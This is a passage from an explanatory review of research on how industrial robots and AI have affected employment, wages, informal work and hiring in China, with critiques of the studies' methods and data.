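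The size of the effect is doubtful because the unit of the robot measure looks wrong. China had about a billion people of working age in 2010, so a difference of 0.0017 robots per person, or 1.7 per thousand, would have put around 400,000 robots in the top quarter of prefectures. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 340,000 in the whole country six years later. If the true figure is 1.7 per million, the gap is five or six robots in an average prefecture, and it is hard to believe that they saved the roughly 5,000 jobs that 0.16 points represents. The imported robots may instead be a sign that a city had modern, well-run factories.

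Tax records suggest that robots cushioned export shocks by helping firms sell more within China. After an export shock, firms in prefectures with more robots increased their domestic sales, while their foreign sales did not change significantly. They also spent more on accommodation, possibly because they sent salespeople to find Chinese customers. Population changes and robot subsidies do not seem to explain the result. Population did not change significantly with robots or the export shock, and leaving out the cities with the largest subsidies made little difference.

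However, gains in domestic sales are the most likely to come at another Chinese city's expense, because the new orders may previously have gone to a factory there.

The gains went mainly to educated workers, especially managers with a degree. Qi and colleagues found that less-skilled migrants gained most. Both results could be true, since the first covers all workers during an export shock and the second covers only rural migrants, but they suggest different policies.

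### Robots that replace workers and robots that assist them

All these studies count a robot as a robot. Wei Xiang and Xiao Yu, in *AI Puzzles*, argue that the type matters. A replacement robot, such as a welding arm, does a job in a worker's place. A collaborative robot, such as an exoskeleton that helps a porter lift heavy loads, makes a worker more productive. In their model:

effective labour = workers without a robot + workers with a collaborative robot × (1 + gain in productivity) + replacement robots

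If a firm with 100 workers adds 20 replacement robots, it has the equivalent of 120 workers. Giving 40 of the workers collaborative robots that raise their output by half has the same effect, since 60 + 40 × 1.5 = 120. Once investment has adjusted, the 100 people working beside replacement robots earn what they did before, and the robots' owners receive the return on the machines. With collaborative robots, the extra output comes from people, so wages rise by whatever is left after paying for the machines. Wei Xiang and Xiao Yu conclude that replacement robots raise output per person but not long-run wages or growth, and that collaborative robots raise all three.

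Their test of this uses 44 cities from 2018 to 2021. They found that replacement robots were associated with higher GDP per head, and collaborative robots with higher wages and faster growth. But they had no count of either type by city, so they used job adverts on Zhaopin, a large recruitment website, as a proxy. Adverts for car workers, machine operators and IT support represented replacement robots, and those for couriers, food delivery riders, live-streamers and online shop staff represented collaborative ones.

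Courier adverts are a poor measure of robot use. They reflect demand for labour, so cities with many of them would tend to have higher wages even if no courier worked with a machine. The period also includes the pandemic, when delivery work boomed. The study doesn't measure employment, so it can't show that collaborative robots add jobs. The distinction between robots that replace workers and robots that work alongside them is still useful for reading the other studies. Wei Xiang and Xiao Yu class most industrial robots as replacements, so evidence from industrial robots may be a poor guide to the effects of collaborative ones.

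### Why the city studies disagree

The table sets out the main studies. "Estimated" means that the researchers used the exposure calculation.

| Study | Period | Robots | People covered | Outcome | With more robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giuntella and Wang | 2000–16 | Estimated | All jobs, but only registered residents | Jobs relative to population | No clear change in total, fall in state sector |
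| Wei, Zhang and Du | 2012–16 | Estimated | People who have already migrated | City where they work | More likely to choose the city |
| Qi and colleagues | 2013–18 | Estimated | Rural migrants still in the city | Employment rate | Rises |
| Ma and colleagues | 2010–16 | Imports up to 2010 | All jobs in the yearbooks | Employment when exports slow | Falls less |
| Yan and colleagues | 2008–22 | Estimated | Mostly locals | Registered unemployment | Rises |
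| Giuntella and colleagues | 2010–16 | Estimated | The same workers over time | Employment and hourly pay | Both fall |

Most of the favourable results come from studies of migrants or of an export shock, and the unfavourable ones from studies of people already in the city. We would expect this pattern if robots made life harder for existing workers while some newcomers found jobs, but also if unsuccessful migrants left.

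Results also depend on which jobs are counted. Lin's *Robots and Informal Employment in China* found that one more robot per thousand workers raised the informal share of employment by 1.16 percentage points between 2010 and 2018, as people moved out of formal jobs. This shift would lower a count of formal jobs but leave a count of everyone with work unchanged.

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about labour force participation. Wang, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Robot Application on Labor Participation*, found that 10% more robots raised it by 2.31%, whereas Giuntella and colleagues found that robots lowered it. Both used household surveys from roughly the same years. Wang and colleagues' survey replaces part of its sample each time, so it includes new arrivals, while Giuntella and colleagues follow people who were there at the start.

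The positive estimate also looks suspiciously large. It implies that a city with twice as many robots as another has about 17% higher participation, even though China had fewer than one robot for every 2,000 workers at the time. Other differences between the cities probably explain much of that gap.

Most of these studies use data that end before 2019. In a 2025 paper covering 2015 to 2023, Xiao Ting, Chen Zhouyong and He Xiaogang found that falling robot prices raised provincial employment rates, according to a summary by Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics. This is the most recent evidence for a net gain, but the summary doesn't give the size of the effect, and 31 provinces is a small sample.

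Researchers could test several of these explanations with data that already exist:

- **Robots:** Ma and colleagues' import records and the estimated measure cover the same prefectures in 2010. Running one equation with each would show whether the choice of measure changes the answer.
- **Comparison:** Wei, Zhang and Du could compare each city with its own past. If the attraction of robots disappears, it probably came from other features of rich coastal cities.
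- **Industry:** Because electronics weighs so heavily in the exposure measure, each team that uses it could repeat its analysis without that industry.
- **Migrants:** The 2010 and 2020 censuses record where people live and where their hukou is. They would show whether the number of migrants in work, and not just the rate, rose in the cities with more robots.

The count of migrants is the most useful of the four because it would distinguish a city that creates jobs from one whose jobless migrants have left. It would not show whether the migrants who left found work elsewhere. To learn that, researchers have to follow people when they move.

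## What happened to individual workers in cities with more robots

Unlike city totals, surveys that interview the same people every few years can show what happened to workers whose jobs disappeared. The main Chinese study of this kind found large losses.

### Fewer people in work, for longer hours

Giuntella and colleagues followed 7,098 non-farm wage workers aged 16 to 59 from 2010 to 2016, using the China Family Panel Studies, a household survey that Peking University runs every two years. They compared each worker with the same worker at other dates, which controls for fixed traits such as schooling. They also controlled for fixed differences between cities and for nationwide changes. The estimate therefore depends on whether workers fared worse in cities where robot exposure rose faster, with European robots again serving as the instrument.

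One standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered a person's probability of being in work by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81%. It raised the probability of being unemployed by 4.3 points and of having left the labour force by 1.2 points, though the 1.2-point rise could be due to chance.

Employment in the sample still rose as robots spread. *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier and more detailed version of the study, reports that about 73% of the workers had a job when first interviewed in 2010, while the average over all four rounds was 81%. If employment rose from 73% to 80% in a city with many new robots and from 73% to 85% in a city with few, the method would find a loss of 5 points.

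The loss is very large for the number of robots involved. If one standard deviation is one robot per thousand workers, and half of a city's workers are non-farm wage workers, a loss of 5.4 points among them comes to 27 jobs per robot. The standard deviation is probably smaller than that, since the average city's exposure rose by only 0.76 between 2000 and 2016, and a smaller one would make the loss per robot even larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate for the United States was about six jobs per robot. The Chinese figure probably includes other effects, such as those of other machinery that the same factories bought or a slump in the industries that use robots most.

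Among people who stayed in work, hourly pay fell by 7.8% and monthly hours rose by 8%. A worker who earned 20 yuan an hour for 220 hours a month would now earn about 18.4 yuan an hour for 238 hours, or about 4,400 yuan a month in both cases. The study found no significant change in annual earnings.

The pay results are weaker than the job results. They cover only 2010 to 2014, because the 2016 survey round did not record the income of people who had kept the same job. In this smaller sample the instrument is much less reliable (its test statistic is 12, against 269 for employment), and the 95% range for hourly pay runs from a fall of 15% to a fall of 1%. Hourly pay is also calculated as earnings divided by hours, so it falls automatically if people report longer hours for the same pay. The hourly pay result therefore adds little evidence beyond the result for hours.

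Giuntella and colleagues think people worked longer to make up for lower hourly pay and because they feared losing their jobs. But employers could equally have caused the longer hours, since a factory that cuts staff may ask the remaining workers to do more overtime for the same monthly wage.

The estimates imply that the total hours this group worked hardly changed. Employment was 6.7% lower relative to its average, but those in work put in 8% more hours, and 0.933 × 1.08 is about 1.01. Hourly pay was lower.

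### Who lost most, and what they did about it

Robots reduced employment most among the least educated. One standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered employment by 7.2 percentage points, or about 9%, among people who had not gone beyond middle school, and by 3.5% among those who had finished high school. It had no clear effect on people with at least three years of college.

The table shows the effects by age in 2010. Apart from hourly pay, the figures are in percentage points.

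| Age in 2010 | In work | Hourly pay | Took technical training | Retired early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | −3.7 | No clear change | +4.2 | No change |
| 25–44 | −4.1 | −8.9% | +1.4 | No change |
| 45–59 | −6.9 | −6.6% | No change | +0.4 |

Only 3.4% of the youngest group had taken technical training in the previous year, so a rise of 4.2 points more than doubles that share. Technical training includes courses in subjects such as computing, accounting, languages and driving, whether the worker or the employer paid. Attendance at political education classes did not change, which suggests that exposed cities were not offering more courses of every kind. The study doesn't show whether the courses helped people find or keep a job. Across all ages, training rose by 1.1 points, about a fifth of the fall in employment.

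Early retirement explains little of the loss either. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share who had left the labour force rose by 2.6 points, and early retirement accounted for 0.4 of those points. The definition misses some cases because it counts a woman as retiring early only if she stops before 50, the age at which women in factory jobs could already retire. A woman who lost her factory job at 52 and took her pension would not count. Still, most of the older people who left the labour force seem to have given up looking for work and had no pension of their own to live on, at least for a time.

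Men lost a little more than women. In the 2022 version, whose estimates are slightly larger throughout, employment fell by 7.0 percentage points among men and 5.6 among women, a small gap compared with the margins of error. Men's hourly pay fell by about 11%, while the fall in women's pay was not statistically significant. Women's working hours rose more than men's.

### Households that borrowed to keep spending

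Some of the jobs lost per robot in the American estimates were in shops and restaurants, because laid-off workers spent less. In the 2022 version of their paper, Giuntella and colleagues found no such fall in spending in China. They estimated that household spending per person rose by 2.4% with one standard deviation more exposure to robots, which is not significantly different from zero. The margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 1%. Savings did not fall significantly either.

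They attribute this to borrowing. The share of households with debts other than a mortgage rose by 1.9 percentage points, from 19.5%, and the amount owed rose by roughly 10%. The first figure is more reliable, because four in five households had no such debt, which makes a percentage change in the amount hard to interpret.

Households could not have covered the lost earnings for long by borrowing this much. Average earnings were about 30,000 yuan a year, so a 5.4-percentage-point lower chance of having a job costs a worker about 1,600 yuan a year on average. In a household of three with one such worker, that is more than 500 yuan per person every year, while the extra debt is about 300 yuan per person in total. Unless the study overestimates the job losses, other relatives' earnings, redundancy pay or help from parents must have covered the rest.

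If spending held up, most of the damage from robots stayed with the workers directly affected rather than spreading to local shops, at least up to 2016. That would make China different from the United States. But loans have to be repaid, so some of the fall in spending may have come later. The sample also leaves out the spending a city lost when migrants stayed away because its factories had stopped hiring.

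The share of children in after-school classes also rose by 4.3 percentage points, from 17.6%, mostly because more of them took extra lessons in subjects such as maths and English. Workers had about 1% fewer children.

### How well the losses hold up

Giuntella and colleagues tested whether something other than robots could explain their results.

A long-run comparison of the first and last rounds covered 5,196 people who had stayed in the same city. One standard deviation more growth in exposure lowered employment by 10.1 points. This cannot be compared directly with the main figure of 5.4 points, because a standard deviation of the change in exposure represents a different number of robots, but it shows that people had not recovered by 2016. Hourly pay fell by 3.4% and hours rose by 4.9%.

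Controlling for each city's imports, exports, foreign investment and foreign firms' output barely changed the results, so factories moving abroad are unlikely to explain the losses.

The 2022 version measures how much the estimate depends on each industry. Electronics accounts for 37% of the weight, construction for 23%, metal products for 15% and cars for only 7%. Leaving electronics out of the exposure measure raised the estimated loss of employment from 6.2 points, that version's main estimate, to 7.0. Leaving out cars instead lowered it to 5.7.

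Robots had no significant effect on where people worked, whatever their age or education, so movement between cities is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

People who answered all four survey rounds were older, less educated and more likely to work in manufacturing than those who missed some, so they were more at risk from robots. Among people with a middling chance of staying in the survey, the loss was smaller but still clear, at 4.7 points.

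The job losses held up in all of these tests. The fall in hourly pay is less robust. It was no longer statistically significant in three of the six extra versions that the 2022 paper reports, though the estimate stayed between 7% and 16%.

Some doubt remains about the effect of robots because the researchers dropped electronics and cars in turn, but not construction, which has the second-largest weight even though builders use few robots. Chinese housebuilding slowed sharply in 2014 and 2015, so cities with many building workers would have lost jobs then even without robots.

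The other doubt is whether the survey measured employment consistently. Niño Zarazúa and Wang, who use later rounds of it, left the 2010 and 2012 rounds out of their main analysis because the questionnaires were inconsistent. A change in the questions would not bias the comparison between cities if it affected them all equally. But if the 2010 round missed more jobs in inland cities than on the coast, employment would seem to rise faster inland afterwards, and the coastal cities, which have more robots, would look worse than they were.

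### Routine jobs and robot-heavy provinces, 2014 to 2022

Niño Zarazúa and Wang study the years when most of China's robots arrived. They scored each occupation by how routine it is, from work that involves analysis or dealing with people at the low end to repetitive work that follows fixed rules at the high end. They based the scores on American descriptions of jobs, adjusted for China's level of development.

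People whose jobs were one standard deviation more routine earned 22% less a year. The gap was about 12% among people of similar age, sex and schooling in the same industry and province. People with a rural hukou had jobs that were a little over half a standard deviation more routine than those of people with an urban hukou.

This is weak evidence about automation, because routine jobs would probably pay less even without robots. The survey follows the same people over time, but the main estimates mostly compare different people, and those in routine work may differ from the rest in ways the survey doesn't record. Niño Zarazúa and Wang call the results associations, not causal effects.

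They also found that routine work was associated with a larger income gap among better-educated people, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that robots hurt the least educated most. Both can be true because a graduate in a routine clerical job can earn far less than other graduates but still more than a welder. But the result is not robust, since it disappeared or reversed in three of four versions when the researchers added the 2010 and 2012 rounds.

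Their robot measure gave different results from the routine scores. They used each province's industries in 2015 and the growth in robot imports since then to estimate its exposure to imported robots. People in more exposed provinces had higher incomes and somewhat higher-status jobs.

Three things weaken this result:

- The car industry accounts for 97% of the weight. The link with income remained when they left cars out, but the exposure measure is still mainly a measure of where China makes vehicles.
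- Provinces with car factories, such as Shanghai and Guangdong, were rich before 2015. With cars left out, comparing each province with its own past reduced the link between exposure and income to almost exactly zero.
- The income figures cover only people with a job or labour income. Average income can rise because the lowest-paid workers have lost their jobs.

One result held up after the adjustment for provinces. Where robot exposure rose, the incomes of people in routine manual work fell behind those of people in analytical jobs, by almost the same amount as without the adjustment. Robots may therefore have widened pay differences even if they did not raise average pay. The measure of robot exposure leaves out robots made in China, which accounted for 57% of robot sales there in 2024.

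### Job gains for women, and jobs without contracts

Two other studies also found that robots hurt many workers, but their results differ on who lost jobs. Zhang and Feng (2026), in *How Does Automation Reshape the Labor Market*, used survey data from 2012 to 2018 and a similar measure of regional exposure. Where exposure rose, employment fell among men and production workers. Wages fell among men and low-skilled workers, and working days got longer, as in the study by Giuntella and colleagues.

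However, they found that automation created jobs for women, whereas Giuntella and colleagues found that women lost almost as many jobs as men. Robots that do the heavy lifting could open production lines to women, and women may also look for work when their husbands lose their jobs. A sample of people who were already wage workers in 2010 would not include a woman who took her first paid job in 2015.

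Zhang and Feng also found that automation eliminated more jobs in economic downturns and fewer where unions were stronger. Ma and colleagues found, by contrast, that robots protected jobs when exports slowed. But the firms in their study coped by selling more within China, which would be much harder in a downturn that also hit Chinese buyers.

A conference paper from August 2026, *Automation, Employment Stability, and Labor Market Precarity among Low-Skilled Workers in China*, is closer to the studies with favourable findings on robots. It matches workers in the 2012, 2016 and 2018 rounds of the China Labor-force Dynamics Survey with data on robots in their industries. More robots slightly raised the chance that a low-skilled person had a full-time job, but significantly lowered the chance of a secure job with a contract. Firms moved towards agency staff, short contracts and informal arrangements.

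This fits Lin's finding that robots raised the informal share of employment. A welder who loses a permanent job and returns to the same factory through an agency is still employed, but the factory can drop him at short notice.

### The people a follow-up survey leaves out

The study follows the workers of 2010, so it shows what happened to them but not to the total number of jobs in the city. Suppose 80 of 100 such workers have jobs. By 2016, robots have replaced five of them, while the city's factories have hired ten other people, including school-leavers, former farmers and migrants from other provinces. The study would record a loss of five jobs, although the city gained five overall.

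The study can also understate job losses. If the factories would have hired 20 newcomers without the robots, the city has 85 jobs instead of 100. Robots have reduced employment by 15 jobs, but the study records a loss of only five because it doesn't count the ten people the factories would otherwise have hired.

The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Giuntella and Wang's province data indicate that fewer migrants arrived, while Qi and colleagues' results suggest that factories kept hiring them. Giuntella and Wang's near-zero estimate for total employment is consistent with newcomers taking new jobs that replaced the ones older workers lost, but it is too imprecise to show whether this happened.

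New jobs are also likely to go to people entering the workforce. In Niño Zarazúa and Wang's data, people born around 1990 did much less routine work than those born around 1960, although some of that gap is probably because many older people farm. A technician's job on a robot line is more likely to go to a 22-year-old with a vocational diploma than to a 50-year-old welder. If so, a study of existing workers will tend to find the displacement effect and miss much of the reinstatement effect.

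The same survey could fill part of the gap, because it also follows the children of the families first interviewed in 2010. Researchers could check whether the share of 22-year-olds with a job changed between 2010 and 2016, and whether the change was different in cities with more robots. That would cover local school-leavers but not migrants from families outside the survey. Factory payroll records would cover both, since they list everyone a firm employs.

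## Employment at firms that adopt robots or AI

Researchers who have company payroll totals and know which firms bought robots or AI don't need to estimate how many machines a city has from its mix of industries.

Studies usually compare firms that adopt a technology with similar firms that don't, before and after adoption. Suppose a cooker factory buys robots in 2015 and grows from 1,000 to 1,200 workers by 2018, while similar factories without robots grow from 1,000 to 1,150. The estimated effect of the robots is 50 extra jobs, or 5% of the 2015 workforce, because the factory would have added the other 150 anyway as the market grew.

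As with cities, the comparison works only if adopters and non-adopters would have grown alike without the machines. Researchers check how they grew in earlier years, and often match each adopter to a non-adopter of similar age, debt and profit. Neither step helps if a factory wins a big contract and then hires workers and buys robots in the same year.

### Robots at firms, measured in two ways

Two well-known Chinese studies have opposite findings. Wang Yongqin and Dong Wen (*Economic Research Journal*, 2020) found that listed manufacturers needed fewer workers as robots spread, while Li Lei, Wang Xiaoxia and Bao Qun (*Management World*, 2021) found that robots raised employment in manufacturing.

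Wang and Dong divided the International Federation of Robotics' total for each industry among firms, which assigns robots even to firms that have none. Li, Wang and Bao used customs records, which identify the firms that imported robots but miss robots made in China. Peng Shuhong (2024), who reviews both in *Artificial Intelligence Application and Enterprise Employment*, argues that dividing up industry totals has no logical basis and that the import data suit only the years before 2013.

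The industry measure is better read as the effect of robots on a whole industry, because it covers both the firms that bought robots and the firms that lost orders to them, while the customs measure identifies the buyers. If buyers gain at their competitors' expense, customs data should show growth and industry data a smaller gain or a loss, which is the pattern here. But like robot exposure in cities, an industry measure also picks up anything else that happened in those industries.

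Other studies based on industry totals are also pessimistic. Song and Zuoma (2022), in *工业机器人如何影响中国劳动力市场?*, found that among listed manufacturers from 2010 to 2019, robots lowered job creation (jobs added at growing firms) and raised job destruction (jobs cut at shrinking ones), and that the losses spread along supply chains. *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure*, which covers listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2019, also reports that robots displaced more jobs than they created, and that the losses fell on middle-skilled workers.

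Lin Ling, Zeng and Xiang (2024), in *机器人兴起对地区养老保险收入的影响*, found that listed companies paid less into the pension system after a sharp rise in robot use, mainly because they employed fewer people and paid them less. In provinces where robot use was one standard deviation higher, the pension fund for urban employees took in about 10% less, and the number of insured workers was lower by almost the same proportion. The provincial figures include workers at competing firms, so they come closer to the total effect on employment than counts of workers at adopting firms do, but they still miss people who moved to jobs without pension contributions.

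Early displacement by robots was small. Cheng Hong, Chen and Li (2018), in *机器人在中国*, used three rounds of an employer survey between 2015 and 2018 to estimate an overall displacement effect of 0.3%. They projected that it would reach 4.7% by about 2025 if investment kept growing at the same pace. Like forecasts of jobs at risk, this projection leaves out any jobs created.

### Listed companies that mention AI

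Peng Shuhong studied the use of AI by listed companies from 2007 to 2021. Because there is no register of which companies use AI, he counted terms such as "machine learning", "smart factory" and "intelligent customer service" in their annual reports. This gave him 29,593 yearly observations. The share of companies whose reports used any of these terms rose from 1% to 62%.

The more often a company mentioned AI in its reports, the more people it employed. At a company of typical size, with about 2,100 workers, one mention rather than none was associated with 100 more workers. Peng Shuhong also compared companies before and after they adopted AI, counting a company as an adopter from the first year its report contained at least three AI terms. Adopters' headcount rose by about 16% relative to other companies.

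In that comparison, adopters and non-adopters had already diverged in one of the years before adoption. The difference disappeared after matching, and the estimate stayed about the same, at 17%. But matching cut the sample from 23,543 observations to 2,936, and the 95% range runs from 7% to 28%. With so few observations, a modest difference in earlier growth could also go undetected.

Peng Shuhong also used outside sources of variation in AI adoption, including a government programme that chose cities for "smart city" pilots. Companies in pilot cities were more likely to adopt AI. The resulting estimate implies that adoption made a company about five times as large, which is not believable. Pilot cities probably attracted investment that helped companies hire whether or not they used AI.

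A company that writes about AI also may not use it. Across industries, the share of companies mentioning AI has a correlation of 0.72 with the number of robots per worker, but some companies may still mention AI mainly to impress investors. Expanding companies have more to write about, and a company that buys a competitor adds the competitor's staff to its headcount without creating jobs.

Peng Shuhong splits the gain in employment into parts that roughly match the effects in the task model:

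- Higher productivity meant that companies needed fewer people for the same output, which took away 6% of the gain.
- Higher sales added 49%. Only a small part of this came from productivity, and he puts the rest down mostly to better products.
- The remaining 57% he attributes to new kinds of work, such as maintaining the AI systems.

That last share is the part that sales and productivity don't explain, so it could include many other factors. The role of sales is more convincing because it fits the theory that automation adds jobs where buyers respond strongly to lower prices. The gain was clear in manufacturing but absent among suppliers of electricity, heat, gas and water, whose customers buy much the same amount whatever the price. But the utilities result rests on only 573 observations.

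While some studies of AI find job growth, *Does artificial intelligence innovation increase firm labor demand?* (Feng and Qiu, 2023) found that, among 385 listed companies from 2016 to 2020, those with more AI innovation needed fewer workers, especially low-skilled and production workers. The study looked at companies that develop AI, whereas Peng Shuhong left out companies that sell AI products, so the two results may describe different businesses.

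Abroad, Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, also found that firms which invested in robots employed more people in total.

### When an adopter takes its competitors' orders

Economists call it business stealing when a firm grows by taking customers from its competitors. Suppose a city has four cooker factories. Each employs 1,000 people and sells 100,000 cookers a month, so it needs 10 workers for every 1,000 cookers. One buys robots, so it needs only 8 workers for every 1,000 cookers, and cuts its price.

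| | Cookers before | Cookers after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with robots | 100,000 | 137,500 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Three competitors together | 300,000 | 285,000 | 3,000 | 2,850 |
| City | 400,000 | 422,500 | 4,000 | 3,950 |

Suppose a cooker maker with 1,000 workers adopts robots and hires 100 more, while its competitors in the same city, with 3,000 workers, lose 150 because the adopter takes some of their customers, an effect called business stealing. The city makes more cookers but has 50 fewer jobs. A study that compared the adopter's 10% growth with the competitors' 5% decline would report that robots raised employment by 15%. It would miss the city's loss and overstate the adopter's gain, because the firms used for comparison lost jobs to the adopter.

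In this example, 15,000 of the adopter's 37,500 extra sales came from local competitors. If only 10,000 had, the competitors would have lost 100 jobs and the city's total employment would not have changed.

Peng Shuhong tried to measure job losses at competitors of companies that adopt AI. When the share of companies in an industry that mention AI rose by 10 percentage points, the industry's other companies employed about 2.8% fewer people (95% range 0.4% to 5.1%). Companies that make AI products gained jobs in cities where more firms used AI.

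Those estimates allow a rough calculation for a hypothetical industry of ten listed companies with 2,000 workers each, three of which already use AI. If a fourth adopts it, that company gains about 190 workers, using Peng Shuhong's estimate for companies with any mention of AI. The six remaining non-adopters lose about 56 each, or some 340 in all, so the industry loses about 150 jobs. With the smallest loss in the range, the six would lose only 50 in total and the industry would gain 140. The industry would also gain jobs if three or fewer non-adopters were left, although by then adopters would probably be taking orders from one another.

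The estimate of the competitors' losses is too weak to settle which of these cases is right. It controls for the city and year but not for fixed differences between industries. If the industries that adopted AI early have smaller companies than mining or shipbuilding, non-adopters in those early industries will look small even if nobody has lost a job.

Chinese researchers who identified the firms adopting robots or AI have mostly found that these firms grew. Such studies can show whether adopters shrink, but not what happens to total employment, because the comparison leaves out most of the places where jobs disappear. Peng Shuhong, who warns against reading his result as a national one, studied only listed companies, so his sample doesn't include workshops that close because a listed competitor has automated. He also excluded companies that were in financial trouble or had left the stock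 market.

Some of the jobs lost may be abroad. In Peng Shuhong's data, the link between AI and employment was 2.7 times as strong at exporters as at other companies, which is consistent with exporters taking sales from foreign firms. But this comparison drops the control for each company's fixed traits, so part of the difference may reflect the larger size of exporters.

### The workers that firms advertise for

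Job adverts show which workers firms want, often before headcounts change. For *How Is AI Shaping the Labor Demands of Enterprises?*, Chen, Gao and Yu (2024) collected more than 100 million adverts posted on Chinese recruitment sites from 2016 to 2020. They matched 4.58 million of them to over 3,700 listed companies and sorted the jobs into routine work, such as assembly and clerical jobs, and non-routine work, such as management, engineering and care.

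They don't observe AI use either. They start with a score for how closely AI's abilities overlap with those each occupation needs, and average the scores over a company's staff. If production workers score 2.5 and technicians 4, a company with 70% production workers and 30% technicians has an exposure of 2.95, and one with the opposite mix has 3.55.

One extra unit of exposure was associated with 42.7% more hiring for non-routine jobs and 25.1% less for routine ones. A whole unit is a very large difference. The two invented companies in the example differ by 0.6, which would correspond to about 26% more non-routine hiring and 15% less routine hiring.

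Exposure depends on the staff a company already has, which is a serious problem for this result. A company full of technicians will advertise for technicians even if AI has no effect on it. Chen, Gao and Yu partly address this by using each company's staff mix in 2016 to predict its later adverts, but a company's mix changes slowly, and they compare different companies rather than each company with its own past.

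Routine hiring fell more at companies with higher average pay and in industries with more routine work. This is better evidence of displacement, as we would expect this pattern if firms were replacing workers with cheaper machines. The fall was concentrated in the smaller half of the listed companies. State-owned companies showed no clear change in either kind of hiring.

The adverts also give a rare direct measure of the reinstatement effect, because some were for occupations that the government officially recognised as new between 2019 and 2021, such as cloud computing engineer and industrial robot maintenance technician. One more unit of exposure raised the chance that a company advertised such a job by 11 percentage points, but raised these jobs' share of its hiring by only 0.28 points.

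Job adverts are a poor measure of total employment, because firms may advertise to replace someone who has left and post no advert when they lay someone off. Online job sites also underrepresent factory work. In the pay analysis by Chen, Gao and Yu, over three quarters of the adverts were for non-routine jobs, whereas two thirds of the staff at the listed companies Peng Shuhong studied did work that he classed as routine.

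### Hiring since ChatGPT

He and Li (2026), in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*, compared Chinese job adverts before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Demand fell much more for routine jobs than for non-routine ones. The drop was concentrated in routine office work and in jobs analysing and processing information, and it was sharper for posts that required no experience. Advertised pay rose, but so did competition for each job.

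It is hard to be sure that AI was responsible. China dropped its zero-COVID controls within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the end of those controls changed hiring in almost every industry. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in China. The pattern across occupations still looks more like an effect of AI than of reopening, since there is no obvious reason why the end of lockdowns would have hurt beginners in clerical work most.

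Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, avoid part of this problem by comparing listed companies' job advertisements before and after the release of Chinese language models. In the year after the release, the companies advertised a larger share of jobs in occupations that AI complements, offered higher pay, and asked for more education and experience. Both studies describe a worse market for beginners, but neither shows that firms employed fewer people overall. Both also cover only the first year or so of tools that are now far more capable.

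Firms may also keep the work but hire flexible workers to do it instead of full-time staff. Liu, Zhang and Tian, in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, used job adverts from 2014 to 2024 and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's exposure to AI raised the share of flexible workers in its hiring by 1.13 percentage points. AI made some tasks simpler and more standard, so firms hired fewer full-time staff with little education or experience and more flexible workers with similar backgrounds.

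Headcounts in company reports can overstate job losses because they usually leave out workers supplied by an agency. If a company replaces 50 clerks with 50 agency workers who use AI, its report shows 50 fewer jobs although the same number of people are at work. If it replaces them with 30 agency workers, the report still shows 50 fewer jobs, without separating the 20 that were lost from the 30 that only became less secure.

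## City studies of AI, jobs and wages

Figures for a whole city include competitors' employees and agency workers, whom company headcounts leave out. To compare cities, researchers need to know how much AI each one uses, but there is no count of AI systems by city, so they use substitutes such as patents and job adverts. Some papers with "artificial intelligence" in the title measure robots instead.

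### Why the robot results may not carry over

AI affects different workers than robots do. In *人工智能对劳动力市场的影响*, Jia and Du (2024) used a survey of Chinese urban workers and found that AI affects professional and technical staff most and manufacturing workers less. A study of robots in Dongguan is therefore of little use for predicting AI's effects in Beijing, which has far more office workers. Jia and Du expected little short-term effect on total employment in China, but AI tools and their use have advanced a good deal since 2024.

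AI also spreads faster than robots. A factory has to buy and install each robot and train someone to run it, while an insurer can give every branch in the country the same software on the same day. This probably makes the effects that all cities share, which city comparisons miss, larger for AI than they were for robots.

In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026) argue that researchers often treat automation, robots and AI as the same thing, although AI can learn. When they add learning to Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, the expected effect on employment gets worse. If software can learn a new task soon after it appears, the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks create work for people, doesn't last as long.

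### AI adverts and pay

Fang and colleagues studied whether wages rise in cities where more employers want AI skills. They collected about 1.6 million job adverts from 2016 to 2024 that contained any of 73 AI-related terms. For each city and year, they counted the adverts, the firms that posted them and the different job titles. They then matched these counts to wages in the 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022 rounds of the China Family Panel Studies, the household survey that Giuntella and colleagues used to study robots. The wage results therefore stop in 2022. The matched sample has 6,905 observations of non-farm wage earners aged 18 to 60.

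The method compares each city with its own past, after allowing for national changes, regional shocks and workers' age, schooling and hours. All three counts went with higher pay:

| AI hiring in the city | Pay with 1,000 more | Pay with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | +0.19% | +2.4% |
| Job titles | +0.34% | +2.5% |
| Firms posting adverts | +1.24% | +2.9% |

The average worker in the sample earned 48,398 yuan a year, so 1,000 more adverts were associated with about 92 yuan more in annual pay (95% range roughly 25 to 160). The gains in the last column are larger because most of the adverts are in a few big cities, which makes the standard deviation about 12,400 adverts, three times the average. The counts are also not adjusted for city size, so 1,000 extra adverts would be a minor change in Beijing but a very large one in a small inland city.

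Women's pay rose by 0.46% for every 1,000 additional adverts, while the estimate for men was close to zero and could be due to chance. Women gained about 1% in manufacturing jobs and 0.65% in sales and hospitality. In education, men gained 2.1% and women 0.9%.

Fang and colleagues think that AI took over routine parts of these jobs and made coordination and dealing with customers more valuable, which helped women because they do more of that work. But the study has no data on workers' tasks or use of AI. The explanation also doesn't show why men who work in shops and hotels, and who deal with customers too, had no clear gain in pay.

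Another study does support the finding for women. Li Lixing and Mo Yiqing (2025) compared occupations instead of cities and found that women's pay relative to men's was about 12% higher in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, according to a review by Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*. But the occupation study used the same household survey as the city study, so the two results are not fully independent.

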